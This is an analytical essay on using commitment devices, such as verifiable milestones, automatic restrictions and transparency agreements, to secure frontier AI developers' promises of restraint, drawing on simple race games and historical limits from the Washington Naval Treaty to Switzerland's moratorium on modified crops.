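# Using commitment technologies to govern advanced AI: verifiable milestones, automatic restrictions and enforced transparency

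## Why promises to develop AI carefully need something to secure them

A commitment technology, or commitment device, is anything that makes a promise impossible to break or penalizes breaking it, in a way that others can observe. In escrow, for example, a house buyer hands the money to a third party and cannot take it back at will, and the seller knows this. Other examples are a bond that a builder forfeits for unfinished work and an arms treaty under which each side admits the other's inspectors. In each case, the recipient can rely on the promise without trusting the character of whoever made it. Economists and political scientists call such a promise a credible commitment.

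Most proposals to apply this idea to advanced AI would bind the frontier developers, the few companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among them) that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Some of their leaders say they would like to go more slowly because they fear that powerful systems built in haste could escape human control. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but added that it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and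 audits. Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

### The problem in a small game

Suppose two developers each choose either to be careful or to race. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because the risk of disaster is higher and neither gains a lead. If only one races, it wins the market and gets 4, while the careful one gets 0. In the table, the first number in each cell is the payoff for the developer in that row.

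| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if both were careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Exchanging promises to be careful does not help, because each developer still gains by breaking its promise. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) calls this inability to make credible promises or threats a commitment problem, and stresses that it can prevent cooperation even between parties who understand each other perfectly.

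Suppose now that the two agree to be careful, that racing comes to light with probability *p*, and that a developer caught racing pays a penalty *F*, measured in the same units as the payoffs. Racing alone then yields 4 − *pF* on average, and carefulness yields 3. Carefulness is stable, in the sense that neither developer gains by departing from it alone, when

*p* × *F* ≥ 1.

The penalty must be at least 1 if detection is certain, 2 if the chance of detection is 50%, and 10 if the chance is 10%. If the penalty also applies to a developer whose rival is racing, the same condition makes being careful at least as good as racing in that case too (0 for being careful against 1 − *pF* for racing). Most agreements, however, release one party once the other has broken them. Mutual racing then remains stable as well, and the two developers can return to it.

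The prisoner's dilemma depends only on the order of the payoffs, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma in order to dispute it, warns readers not to put weight on the specific numbers. But the penalty needed to secure a promise depends on how much a developer gains by racing alone, which nobody has measured. If a lead over rivals is worth tens of billions of dollars, a fine of a few million will not secure the promise, and no penalty can cost a company more than it owns.

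*Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that each company can slow its own pace but not its rivals'. Gan models three competing developers passing through a "takeoff period", from the first AI system that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the developers race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on the share of computing power that goes into capability research would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability to about 4%. If only one developer adopts the rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the intensity of competition in the model so that racing developers would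 choose that speed.

### If a developer prefers to be careful when its rival is

Some dispute that the developers, or the states behind them, are in a prisoner's dilemma. An uncontrolled system would ruin its own maker too, they argue, so the payoff for racing alone should be lower, say 2 instead of 4. A developer then prefers to be careful if its rival is careful (3 against 2) and to race if its rival races (1 against 0). Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, and the developers race only because each fears being the one careful party. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls this a trust dilemma and argues that it describes a race between the United States and China towards superintelligence.

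The change affects what a device has to do. In the trust dilemma, a developer doesn't need the threat of a penalty to be careful, only enough confidence that its rival will be careful too. With the payoffs just given, being careful is the better choice if the rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. If mutual carefulness were worth 10 instead of 3, about 11% would be enough. Katzke and Futerman make the general point that the more the parties stand to lose from a race, the less perfect their knowledge of each other needs to be.

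Which game the players face depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about states, finds that a race is the only stable outcome when two rivals are nearly level and each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. As the feared cost of losing control rises, a mutual pause becomes stable if each side trusts the other, and eventually each side would pause on its own. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern for two profit-seeking firms: racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low, racing and restraint are both equilibria when it is moderate, and restraint is the only equilibrium when it is high. Both results assume that the players agree on the risk, but real developers do not, and outsiders cannot observe their beliefs. It therefore seems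 prudent to design for the prisoner's dilemma, since a penalty large enough to work there also removes the fear that drives the trust dilemma.

### What a commitment has to contain

A commitment needs terms clear enough that both sides would agree on whether someone has broken them. "We will develop AI responsibly" fails this test, because a developer can describe almost any conduct as responsible.

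A commitment also has to be observable. Leskelä, whose work on commitment is discussed below, gives a Cold War example in which the Soviet Union reportedly built a system to guarantee nuclear retaliation and then hardly mentioned it to outsiders, which defeated much of the purpose. Others must also observe the commitment in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies a verified pause between two countries and concludes that it holds only while each side still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that a race can sustain itself forever when news of a rival's stop travels too slowly. They also find that at middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make things worse at first, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

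A commitment has to be difficult to reverse. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" devices, which attach a penalty to breaking the promise, from "hard" ones, which remove the option, as when an invading general burns his army's boats to prevent retreat. A company policy that the board can quickly rewrite is neither kind of device.

Often a commitment must also be conditional on what others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if one developer binds itself to be careful no matter what, its rival gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing, so it races. If the first developer instead binds itself to be careful if and only if the rival is, the rival gets 3 for being careful and 1 for racing, so it is careful. In the trust dilemma even the unconditional promise works, since the rival gets 3 for being careful and 2 for racing. Conditional promises are harder to build because they must specify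 the other side's conduct as well as one's own, but they exist. Dafoe and colleagues cite the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states agree to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have agreed to do the same.

### Commitment, verification and enforcement

Commitment means binding oneself in advance. Verification means establishing whether a party has done what it promised, and enforcement means preventing a breach or penalizing it. In the condition above, verification determines *p*, enforcement determines *F*, and the commitment fixes both before a party is tempted to break its promise.

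Katzke and Futerman distinguish commitment devices from verification by their effect on payoffs. A commitment device changes what a player gains from each choice. Verification leaves the payoffs unchanged but gives each side grounds for confidence about the other, which is enough in a trust dilemma but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic device could change the payoffs between states that believe their survival is at stake, so they rest their case on verification. Companies are different because courts and regulators can impose real penalties on them.

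*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes verification, which gives guarantees about what has happened so far, from enforcement, which can extend them to the future. Stopping a breach limits the damage but, unlike punishing it, gives developers no reason not to try. Suppose that an inspector who catches a racing developer merely stops it, leaving it with the payoff of 3 it would have had anyway. If the probability of detection is *p*, the expected payoff from racing alone is then 4 − *p*, which is more than 3 unless detection is certain.

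### The families of device

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* classifies the ways in which future AI systems might make binding commitments to one another. Most of these mechanisms and their weaknesses have counterparts among the companies that build AI systems.

Law and contract are the most familiar kind of commitment technology, and they are already used throughout commerce. A contract binds the parties who consent to it, and a court can hold them liable for a breach. Developers who will act only if others do could use an assurance contract, in which a promise takes effect only if enough others make it, as with a pledge on the fundraising site Kickstarter. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar promise among AI agents that might one day run AI companies. Each would agree not to build systems beyond a certain capability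 without sufficient safeguards, so long as the others did the same. No developer has yet signed a contract of this kind with its rivals.

Money can secure a promise if whoever makes the promise would lose the money by breaking it, as with escrow, a forfeitable deposit or an investment that pays off only if the promise is kept. The industry's largest financial commitments currently work against promises to be careful, because a company with such large bills to pay has in effect committed itself to speed. *Who Can Say No?* cites an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic alone entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years.

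Reputation works as collateral because a developer that breaks its word loses the trust of customers, employees and regulators. Leskelä groups it with repeated dealings and the capacity to punish, but notes a serious flaw. When the stakes grow over time, even a party that plans to cheat eventually will behave honestly while they are low, so a good record is little evidence of how it will act once they are high. This matters for AI because the temptation to race is likely to be greatest near the end. A later section covers how developers' own promises have fared under competition.

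Delegation to a third party takes several forms in Leskelä's taxonomy. In strategic delegation, a principal hands a decision to an agent with different incentives. A manager who is responsible for keeping the firm in its market, rather than for its profits, will respond to a new competitor in ways that the owner could not credibly threaten. An AI developer could likewise give the power to approve a release to people whose pay does not depend on it, but outsiders would have to believe that these people are independent, and that requires a further commitment. A central arbitrator would be a system that the parties build together, with far more computing power than any of them has, to check whether they mean what they promise. Building it jointly keeps any one party from biasing it, but may cost more than the agreements are worth. The nearest human equivalent is a jointly funded inspectorate.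 In a decentralised network, two parties who do not trust each other deal through a third party they both trust. Two rival developers who accept the same auditor are in this position.

The last family consists of hardware and software that carry out a promise automatically. Leskelä's automated mechanisms are credible because they are simple enough for outsiders to understand, but that simplicity also makes them rigid. Smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that transfer money when stated conditions hold, are already in use, but Chan and colleagues observe that they are of little use without a reliable digital connection to the relevant facts. They have no such connection to whether a laboratory has been careful. Devices that would enforce rules on the chips themselves, such as the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), are still proposals. Leskelä also considers mutual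 transparency, in which AI systems read each other's code and condition their behaviour on it, but today's neural networks are too opaque for that. Companies are also opaque, and they can't let outsiders look inside without revealing some of their secrets.

Any of these devices can secure a harmful promise as easily as a good one, and rivals may compete to bind themselves first, a danger known as a commitment race.

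### Where a limit can attach

A developer builds a frontier model in overlapping stages. It first trains a very large neural network on text and other data, using many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It then trains the model further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff and sometimes outsiders test what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The company may then use the model internally, especially for its own AI research, before releasing it to customers through an app or a programming interface.

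A limit can apply at each stage of development and deployment. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) describe an agreement under which a developer must win approval for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, before development and deployment. The developer could submit one safety case for using a model in internal research and another for offering it to the public. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A rule that applies only to public release would not stop a firm from building that lead internally.

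Limits can also govern how a developer divides its computing power, since the same chips serve customers, capability research and safety research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) lists four options from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities, with all computing power serving customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
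- a lag on the models used in AI research, for example nine months;
- a ceiling on risk, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The options differ greatly in how easily an outsider could check them. Inspectors can count chips and examine records of their use, but two honest assessors may differ by a factor of ten on a 1% risk. A limit that is easy to check can still be weak. In Gan's model, halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff period only from 18 months to about 22, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

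Three instruments turn such limits into commitments. A milestone is a defined state of a model, safeguard or project on which a permission or restriction depends, and it supplies the clear terms. An automatic restriction takes effect when its trigger occurs, without a fresh decision, so no one has to find the courage to act against a rival or their own company when doing so is hardest. A transparency agreement commits a party to disclose specified information, or give specified access, to named parties, and it raises the chance of detecting a breach.

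For example, a developer could agree to report the results of a fixed test of automated research ability to an outside examiner within a week of each run. If a model exceeded a set score, the developer's cloud provider would withhold the chips for the next training run until the examiner had accepted the safeguards. The score is the milestone, the withheld chips are the automatic restriction, and the duty to report is the transparency agreement. The arrangement fails if the developer can secretly run the test on a weaker version of the model or rent chips from another provider.

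## What earlier binding limits on technology achieved

No AI developer has yet worked under such a device, but over the past century governments and scientists have bound themselves to limit other technologies. They have paused battleship construction, halted some gene-splicing experiments, banned biological weapons and one class of missile, phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, capped Iran's nuclear programme and, in Switzerland, kept genetically modified crops out of the fields. In each case somebody stood to gain by breaking or leaving the limit, and in several cases somebody broke or left it.

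### Battleships: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the surviving naval powers resumed building on a huge scale. The historian Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, recounts that the Japanese parliament voted for a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, while Congress approved the largest naval expansion in American history. According to a U.S. Navy history, American voters rejected President Wilson's agenda, including a 1919 plan for more than 50 first-line ships, and his successor, Warren Harding, took up arms limitation because it was popular. In Japan, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō saw that a limit on his own fleet would also shrink the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

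The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. It limited "capital ships", which in practice meant battleships and battlecruisers (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The treaty capped replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. With a few named exceptions, the signatories could not begin building capital ships for ten years from 12 November 1921, and new ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches. After the treaty took effect in August 1923, the three largest navies had six months to disarm their surplus ships and eighteen months to sink them, break them up or convert them into targets.

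The treaty provided for no inspectors and no penalties. The parties had to tell one another the tonnage, dimensions and dates of each replacement ship, and battleships were hard to hide because they spent years in a dockyard. Japan did manage to conceal the true size of the *Yamato* class, which it began in 1937, after the treaty had lapsed. The only consequence a cheating party could expect was that its rivals would start building too. Harding had made that threat part of his plan for the conference, telling his secretary of state that the United States would declare a naval race if persuasion failed.

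For about five years the arrangement worked much as intended. According to Dingman, the navies scrapped their ships precisely as the treaty directed, and finance ministers cut defence budgets. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* records that the powers agreed in London in 1930 not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. This extended the ten-year pause to fifteen years.

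Navies shifted their building to ships the treaty did not limit. A warship counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, a navy could have any number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines below that threshold. In 1925 the head of the US Navy asked for cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest ships that would not count as capital ships. The Royal Navy laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the American and Japanese navies together. The treaty also let each party convert two hulls that it would otherwise have scrapped into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons. A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to cap the smaller ships, and the powers did not agree on a cap until 1930.

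Any party could end the treaty for all of them by giving two years' notice, but it could not expire before 31 December 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934. Part of its navy had resented the 60% ratio from the start and wanted at least 70%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get the 1930 treaty approved, and an assailant shot him six weeks later. In the following years the treaty's opponents drove its supporters out of influential posts in the navy. Japan then demanded parity, and on 15 January 1936 its delegates walked out of the last conference. Dingman adds an economic reason for the collapse. In the 1920s governments thought spending less on warships would make them prosperous, and by the mid-1930s they thought the opposite.

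### Gene splicing: the moratorium of 1974 and the NIH guidelines

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. They proposed this limit in response to a conjectured danger, since nobody had yet been harmed. Berg's group had no power to enforce it, but scientists appear to have respected it.

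The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, under containment that was stricter for experiments with higher estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of American biology, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment and a short list of forbidden experiments. Committees at each university checked the work, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its NIH money. Companies took no NIH money, so they had no duty to comply, though several said they would.

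NIH penalized Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, by withdrawing part of his funding after he treated two patients with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval. He had treated them in Italy and Israel. Other researchers moved abroad lawfully, including a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene and took its work to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England in 1978. Its rivals at the new company Genentech and a Californian hospital succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, which kept them clear of the strictest rules. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1979, as experience did not bear out the original fears, but they still apply to the institutions it funds.

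### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975 and now has more than 180 parties. It forbids them to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. Whether an activity is banned therefore depends on its purpose, which outsiders can rarely determine because the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

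The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, and a state can withdraw with three months' notice. The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three depositaries, expanded its weapons programme after signing and hid it behind a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on bad meat. President Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed, but nobody imposed a penalty under the treaty.

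Negotiators spent much of the 1990s drafting a system of declarations and visits to check compliance with the ban on biological weapons. The United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of honest laboratories. The US had already given up its own offensive programme in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones.

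### Missiles: the INF Treaty

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 provided for inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years of the treaty's entry into force in June 1988. They destroyed 2,692 missiles, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

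Each side sent inspectors to count the other's missiles, watch their destruction and visit declared sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Inspectors also stayed permanently outside one missile factory in each country. Under the treaty's terms, inspections ended after thirteen years, in 2001, but the ban itself had no end date. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty set no penalty for a breach, so the Americans' main remedy was to leave on six months' notice, which they did in August 2019. They also left because China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of this class. The treaty never banned missiles launched from ships and aircraft, and both powers kept them.

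### Ozone: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, also signed in 1987, limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Each cut took effect automatically on a set date. Richer countries had to freeze CFC consumption at its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and 50% from 1998. Developing countries got ten more years and, later, a fund to pay for new equipment. The parties then moved the dates forward, and richer countries gave up almost all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010. The parties can tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a sufficiently large vote, which binds every party without a new round of ratification.

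Governments report their own figures to a committee. A country that falls short usually gets help and a timetable, although the parties can suspend some of its treaty rights, including trade rights. The treaty is harsher on outsiders, because parties may not trade in the controlled chemicals with them. Staying out therefore meant losing suppliers and customers, and every UN member eventually joined. A party may leave on a year's notice after its first four years, but none has.

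Atmospheric measurements provided a check on compliance with the Montreal Protocol that no government controlled. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Further measurements traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Most of the industry had moved lawfully to substitutes, but some of these were powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the protocol agreed to cut those too.

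### Iran's nuclear programme

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years, far below weapons grade, and to hold no more than 300 kilograms of it. It also had to remove about two-thirds of its roughly 19,000 centrifuges. The main nuclear sanctions ended only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified in January 2016 that Iran had taken the steps it promised.

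The Security Council resolution behind the Iran nuclear deal contained a penalty known as "snapback". If a participant complained of significant non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, and so use a power that normally protects the accused state to bring the sanctions back.

Nothing comparable bound the United States, which left in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. When the United States tried to invoke snapback in 2020, most of the Security Council replied that it had given up the right by leaving. Britain, France and Germany invoked it on 28 August 2025, weeks before the option was due to expire and two months after Israel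 and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A resolution to keep the UN sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, and they returned on the night of 27 September. Iran, Russia and China called this invalid. Snapback worked as its drafters intended, but it did not restore the limits on Iran's enrichment. The IAEA estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% before the bombing.

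### Switzerland's moratorium on modified crops

In 2005, 55% of Swiss voters approved a five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops commercially, according to *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln* by the science journalist Gina Buhl. Growers need a permit, and the authorities may not issue any until the moratorium expires. Planting without a permit is an offence under the Gene Technology Act. Field trials remain legal, as do imports of modified food and animal feed if the authorities approve them. The authorities have approved one strain of soya and three of maize, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page by the federal biosafety committee (SECB).

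The ban would have lapsed if parliament had done nothing, but parliament has extended it five times, to 2013, 2017, 2021, 2025 and now the end of 2030. (Buhl counts four extensions, but the ETH Board's *Gene Technology Act* lists the one to 2025 as the fourth.) The reason given was repeatedly that the rules to replace the ban were unfinished. The government, the Swiss Federal Council (2009), proposed a first extension of three years. The conditions for growing modified crops, including ways to keep them apart from conventional ones, had to be settled by November 2013, according to the Federal Council's *GMO-free agriculture*. A national research programme then found no environmental risks specific to modified crops, but parliament extended the ban again, according to a later Federal Council dispatch. For the extension to 2025, the Federal Council cited new questions raised by gene editing.

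In 2025 Switzerland's law on gene-edited plants was still not ready, and Swissinfo reported worries about a legal vacuum if the ban lapsed. A parliamentary committee had suggested extending the ban by two years, but the Federal Council asked for five to avoid the burden of another extension. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42 and the upper house by 27 to 14.

Critics say the ban is no longer justified. The University of St. Gallen policy brief *Gentechnikrecht im Wandel* argues that it needs rethinking because evidence increasingly shows that modified plants are no riskier than conventional ones. *Gentech-Moratorium*, from the business federation economiesuisse, calls the continuing ban a bad sign for innovation in Switzerland. The Aargau chamber of commerce complained in a submission published by Demokratis (2021) that research investment was staying away and international firms were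 settling in friendlier countries. Both business groups have a stake in the issue, and the size of any such loss is unknown.

### The cases side by side

| Limit | Trigger | Who checked | Cost of a breach | Way out | What happened | Where activity moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington treaty:** battleships | Entry into force in 1923; pause dated from November 1921 | The navies themselves | None set; rivals could build | Two years' notice, ending it for all | Held until the end of 1936 | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft carriers |
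| **Gene splicing:** two kinds of experiment, then graded containment | Scientists' letter of 1974; NIH guidelines of 1976 | Colleagues, then university committees and NIH | Loss of NIH money | Do without NIH money | Seven-month halt; guidelines looser since 1979 but still in force | Companies, foreign laboratories |
| **Biological Weapons Convention:** germs and toxins as weapons | Entry into force in 1975 | Nobody | Complaint to the Security Council | Three months' notice | In force; a vast Soviet breach | Secret plants |
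| **INF Treaty:** ground-launched missiles, 500–5,500 km | Three-year schedule from 1988 | Each side's inspectors, until 2001 | None set; the other side could leave | Six months' notice | 2,692 missiles destroyed; ended in 2019 | Ships and aircraft; China |
| **Montreal Protocol:** CFCs, halons and later others | Calendar dates from 1989 | Governments' reports; scientists sampling the air | Possible loss of treaty and trading rights | One year's notice, after four years | In force; CFC production nearly gone | Substitutes; some illegal production |
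| **Iran deal:** enriched uranium and centrifuges | Verified steps in January 2016 | IAEA inspectors | UN sanctions back after 30 days | No notice period | Iran kept the limits for three and a half years; sanctions back in 2025 | Iran's own programme, beyond the limits |
| **Swiss moratorium:** commercial growing of modified crops | Popular vote in 2005 | Permit authorities | Criminal penalties | Lapses unless parliament renews it | Five extensions, to the end of 2030 | Imports, field trials, perhaps research abroad |

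### Which features go with durability

A treaty can remain in force while a party violates it. The Biological Weapons Convention is the oldest of these treaties still in force, and it suffered the largest breach. How long a treaty has lasted is therefore a poor measure of its success without evidence of whether the parties complied.

Inspection is a poor predictor of how long a limit lasts. The INF Treaty and the Iran deal had the most intrusive inspections, but the treaty lasted 31 years and the deal began to break down after little more than two. The navies of the 1920s scrapped their ships on time without any inspectors. Whether others can see a breach does seem to matter. Battleships were visible in dockyards and monitoring stations could detect CFCs in the air, while Soviet biological weapons plants looked like ordinary factories. The Biological Weapons Convention combined a low chance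 of detection with a penalty close to zero, conditions that favor cheating in the game between two developers, and the Soviet Union cheated. The alleged Russian breach of the INF Treaty also fits this pattern, since the American accusation concerned a missile that appeared after inspections had ended.

Penalties have a mixed record. The most effective was the Montreal Protocol's ban on trading ozone-depleting substances with non-members, which made joining cheaper than staying out and put more pressure on outsiders as membership grew. The most carefully designed was the snapback of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal. Like a stock-market trading halt, it needed no further decision once triggered, and it took effect despite opposition from two permanent members of the Security Council. But it enforced only Iran's commitments, so when the United States stopped keeping its side of the deal, Iran's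 only comparable response was to stop keeping its own.

The survival of these limits correlates more closely with ease of revision than with any other feature. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten its schedule by a vote, NIH can rewrite its guidelines, and the Swiss parliament sets a new end date every few years. All three limits are still in force. The Washington treaty, the INF Treaty and the Iran deal could change only with the agreement of rivals, and all three broke down when one party no longer liked the terms. But the three easily revised limits are also the only ones that concern civilian science and industry, so we cannot tell from these cases whether ease of revision preserved them or whether civilian limits are easier to keep.

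The length of the notice period mattered less than the ability of a single party to end the treaty for everyone. Japan gave the full two years' notice, and the other powers used the time to prepare for the treaty's end. When one party can end a limit for everyone, the limit lasts only as long as the least satisfied party wants it, and Japan was the least satisfied from the beginning. A commitment device for AI developers would have the same weakness if it gave one company a permanently smaller share of computing power than its rivals.

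These seven cases cannot settle what binding limits achieve, because they differ in too many ways at once. They are also famous cases, chosen because each left a text and a clear story. Limits that never got past negotiation, like the naval limits discussed at Geneva in 1927, are mostly missing, as are all the limits that nobody proposed. Countries also tend to sign agreements to do what they already intended. The United States had given up biological weapons before it promised to, so its compliance is little evidence of the promise's effect.

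### Does restraint work only where it is cheap?

Some advocates of halting AI development reply to fatalists that humanity holds back from technologies quite often. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, matches its articles with precedents, including the Washington treaty's list of ships to scrap and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most observers credit with keeping the number of nuclear powers down. The Washington treaty supports the advocates' argument well. In 1921 admirals and politicians regarded battleships as the core of national power, and three countries were building them at great expense, yet all three destroyed some that were already afloat. Even without a treaty, many countries forbid cloning human beings, and nobody has credibly reported doing it.

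The opposing view is that restraint holds only where people did not much want the technology. Winston Churchill, then Britain's finance minister, took roughly this line after the failure at Geneva. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, he thought that reason and each country's finances really limited navies, and that treaties were pleasant but unnecessary. The Swiss environment minister, Albert Rösti, said something similar about crops in the 2025 debate. Wild beim Wild's *Extension of the moratorium on genetic engineering*, an article on a campaign site, reports that he told the upper house that conventional genetic modification had not delivered what its promoters promised, and that parliament had therefore been right to extend the ban. VLOG's *Switzerland extends moratorium also for new genetic engineering* reports that a survey paid for by Syngenta and Bayer, two makers of modified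 seed, found that 73% of the Swiss rejected such crops and 79% wanted a longer moratorium. The other cases also fit this view, since the INF Treaty left both sides with missiles at sea and in the air, and the makers of CFCs had substitutes to sell.

One way to judge between these views is to look at cases where demand rose while a limit was in place. Japan wanted a larger fleet and left the naval treaties. Russia and the United States both saw a use for medium-range missiles, and the treaty banning them ended. Gene splicing became an industry and NIH loosened its rules, although the evidence on safety improved at the same time. Switzerland's limit on genetically modified crops is now being tested in the same way. The supermarket chains Coop and Migros have never sold conventionally modified food, but Buhl reports that both have joined an association that campaigns for gene-edited crops. In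 June 2026 the European Parliament voted to treat plants with small edits much like ordinary ones, and Schuller (2026), in *Gentech*, reports that both Swiss camps are demanding that their government act. Opponents of the technology had already submitted a proposal for stricter rules in February, with more than 133,000 signatures by their own count, according to Marjanović (2026), in *New initiative wants to ban genetically modified meat*.

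The sceptics therefore have the stronger argument about limits meant to last against strong demand. They are less convincing when they treat demand as fixed. The Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs while people still wanted them. Its fixed schedule assured manufacturers that substitutes would have a market, the substitutes got cheaper, and further cuts became easier to accept. People can also call a technology "not much wanted" only after it has been restrained. Few would have said that of battleships in 1920. And a limit that eventually fails can still cause a useful delay. The naval powers built hardly any new battleships for some fifteen years, which is far longer than most proposals for slowing AI would require.

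The naval powers' use of that time is less encouraging. Dingman argues that the limits pushed American admirals to rethink carriers, submarines and long-range operations, and that this helped them win the war in the Pacific. A limit on computing power could likewise push AI developers towards more efficient algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs.

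Advanced AI also differs from most of these technologies in who bears the financial cost of restraint. A government that builds fewer battleships saves money, as governments did under the treaty of the 1920s. But when a company holds back a model, it loses revenue, and so do its customers in every trade that would have used it. CFCs were commercial too, but they had only a handful of uses, and other gases could replace them in refrigerators. Gene splicing is the closest match because it is a general method with wide scientific and commercial uses. The outright halt on it lasted seven months, then gave way to safety rules backed by a funder whose money most of the field needed. Frontier AI developers depend on no single public funder, though they do depend on a small number of suppliers of chips and computing power.

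## How far AI developers' promises have held against competition

No public funder could set rules for the whole field, so frontier developers began by making their own promises. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have outsiders test their models before release, find ways to label AI-generated material, and protect their model weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could use to run a copy. Eight more companies signed that September. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

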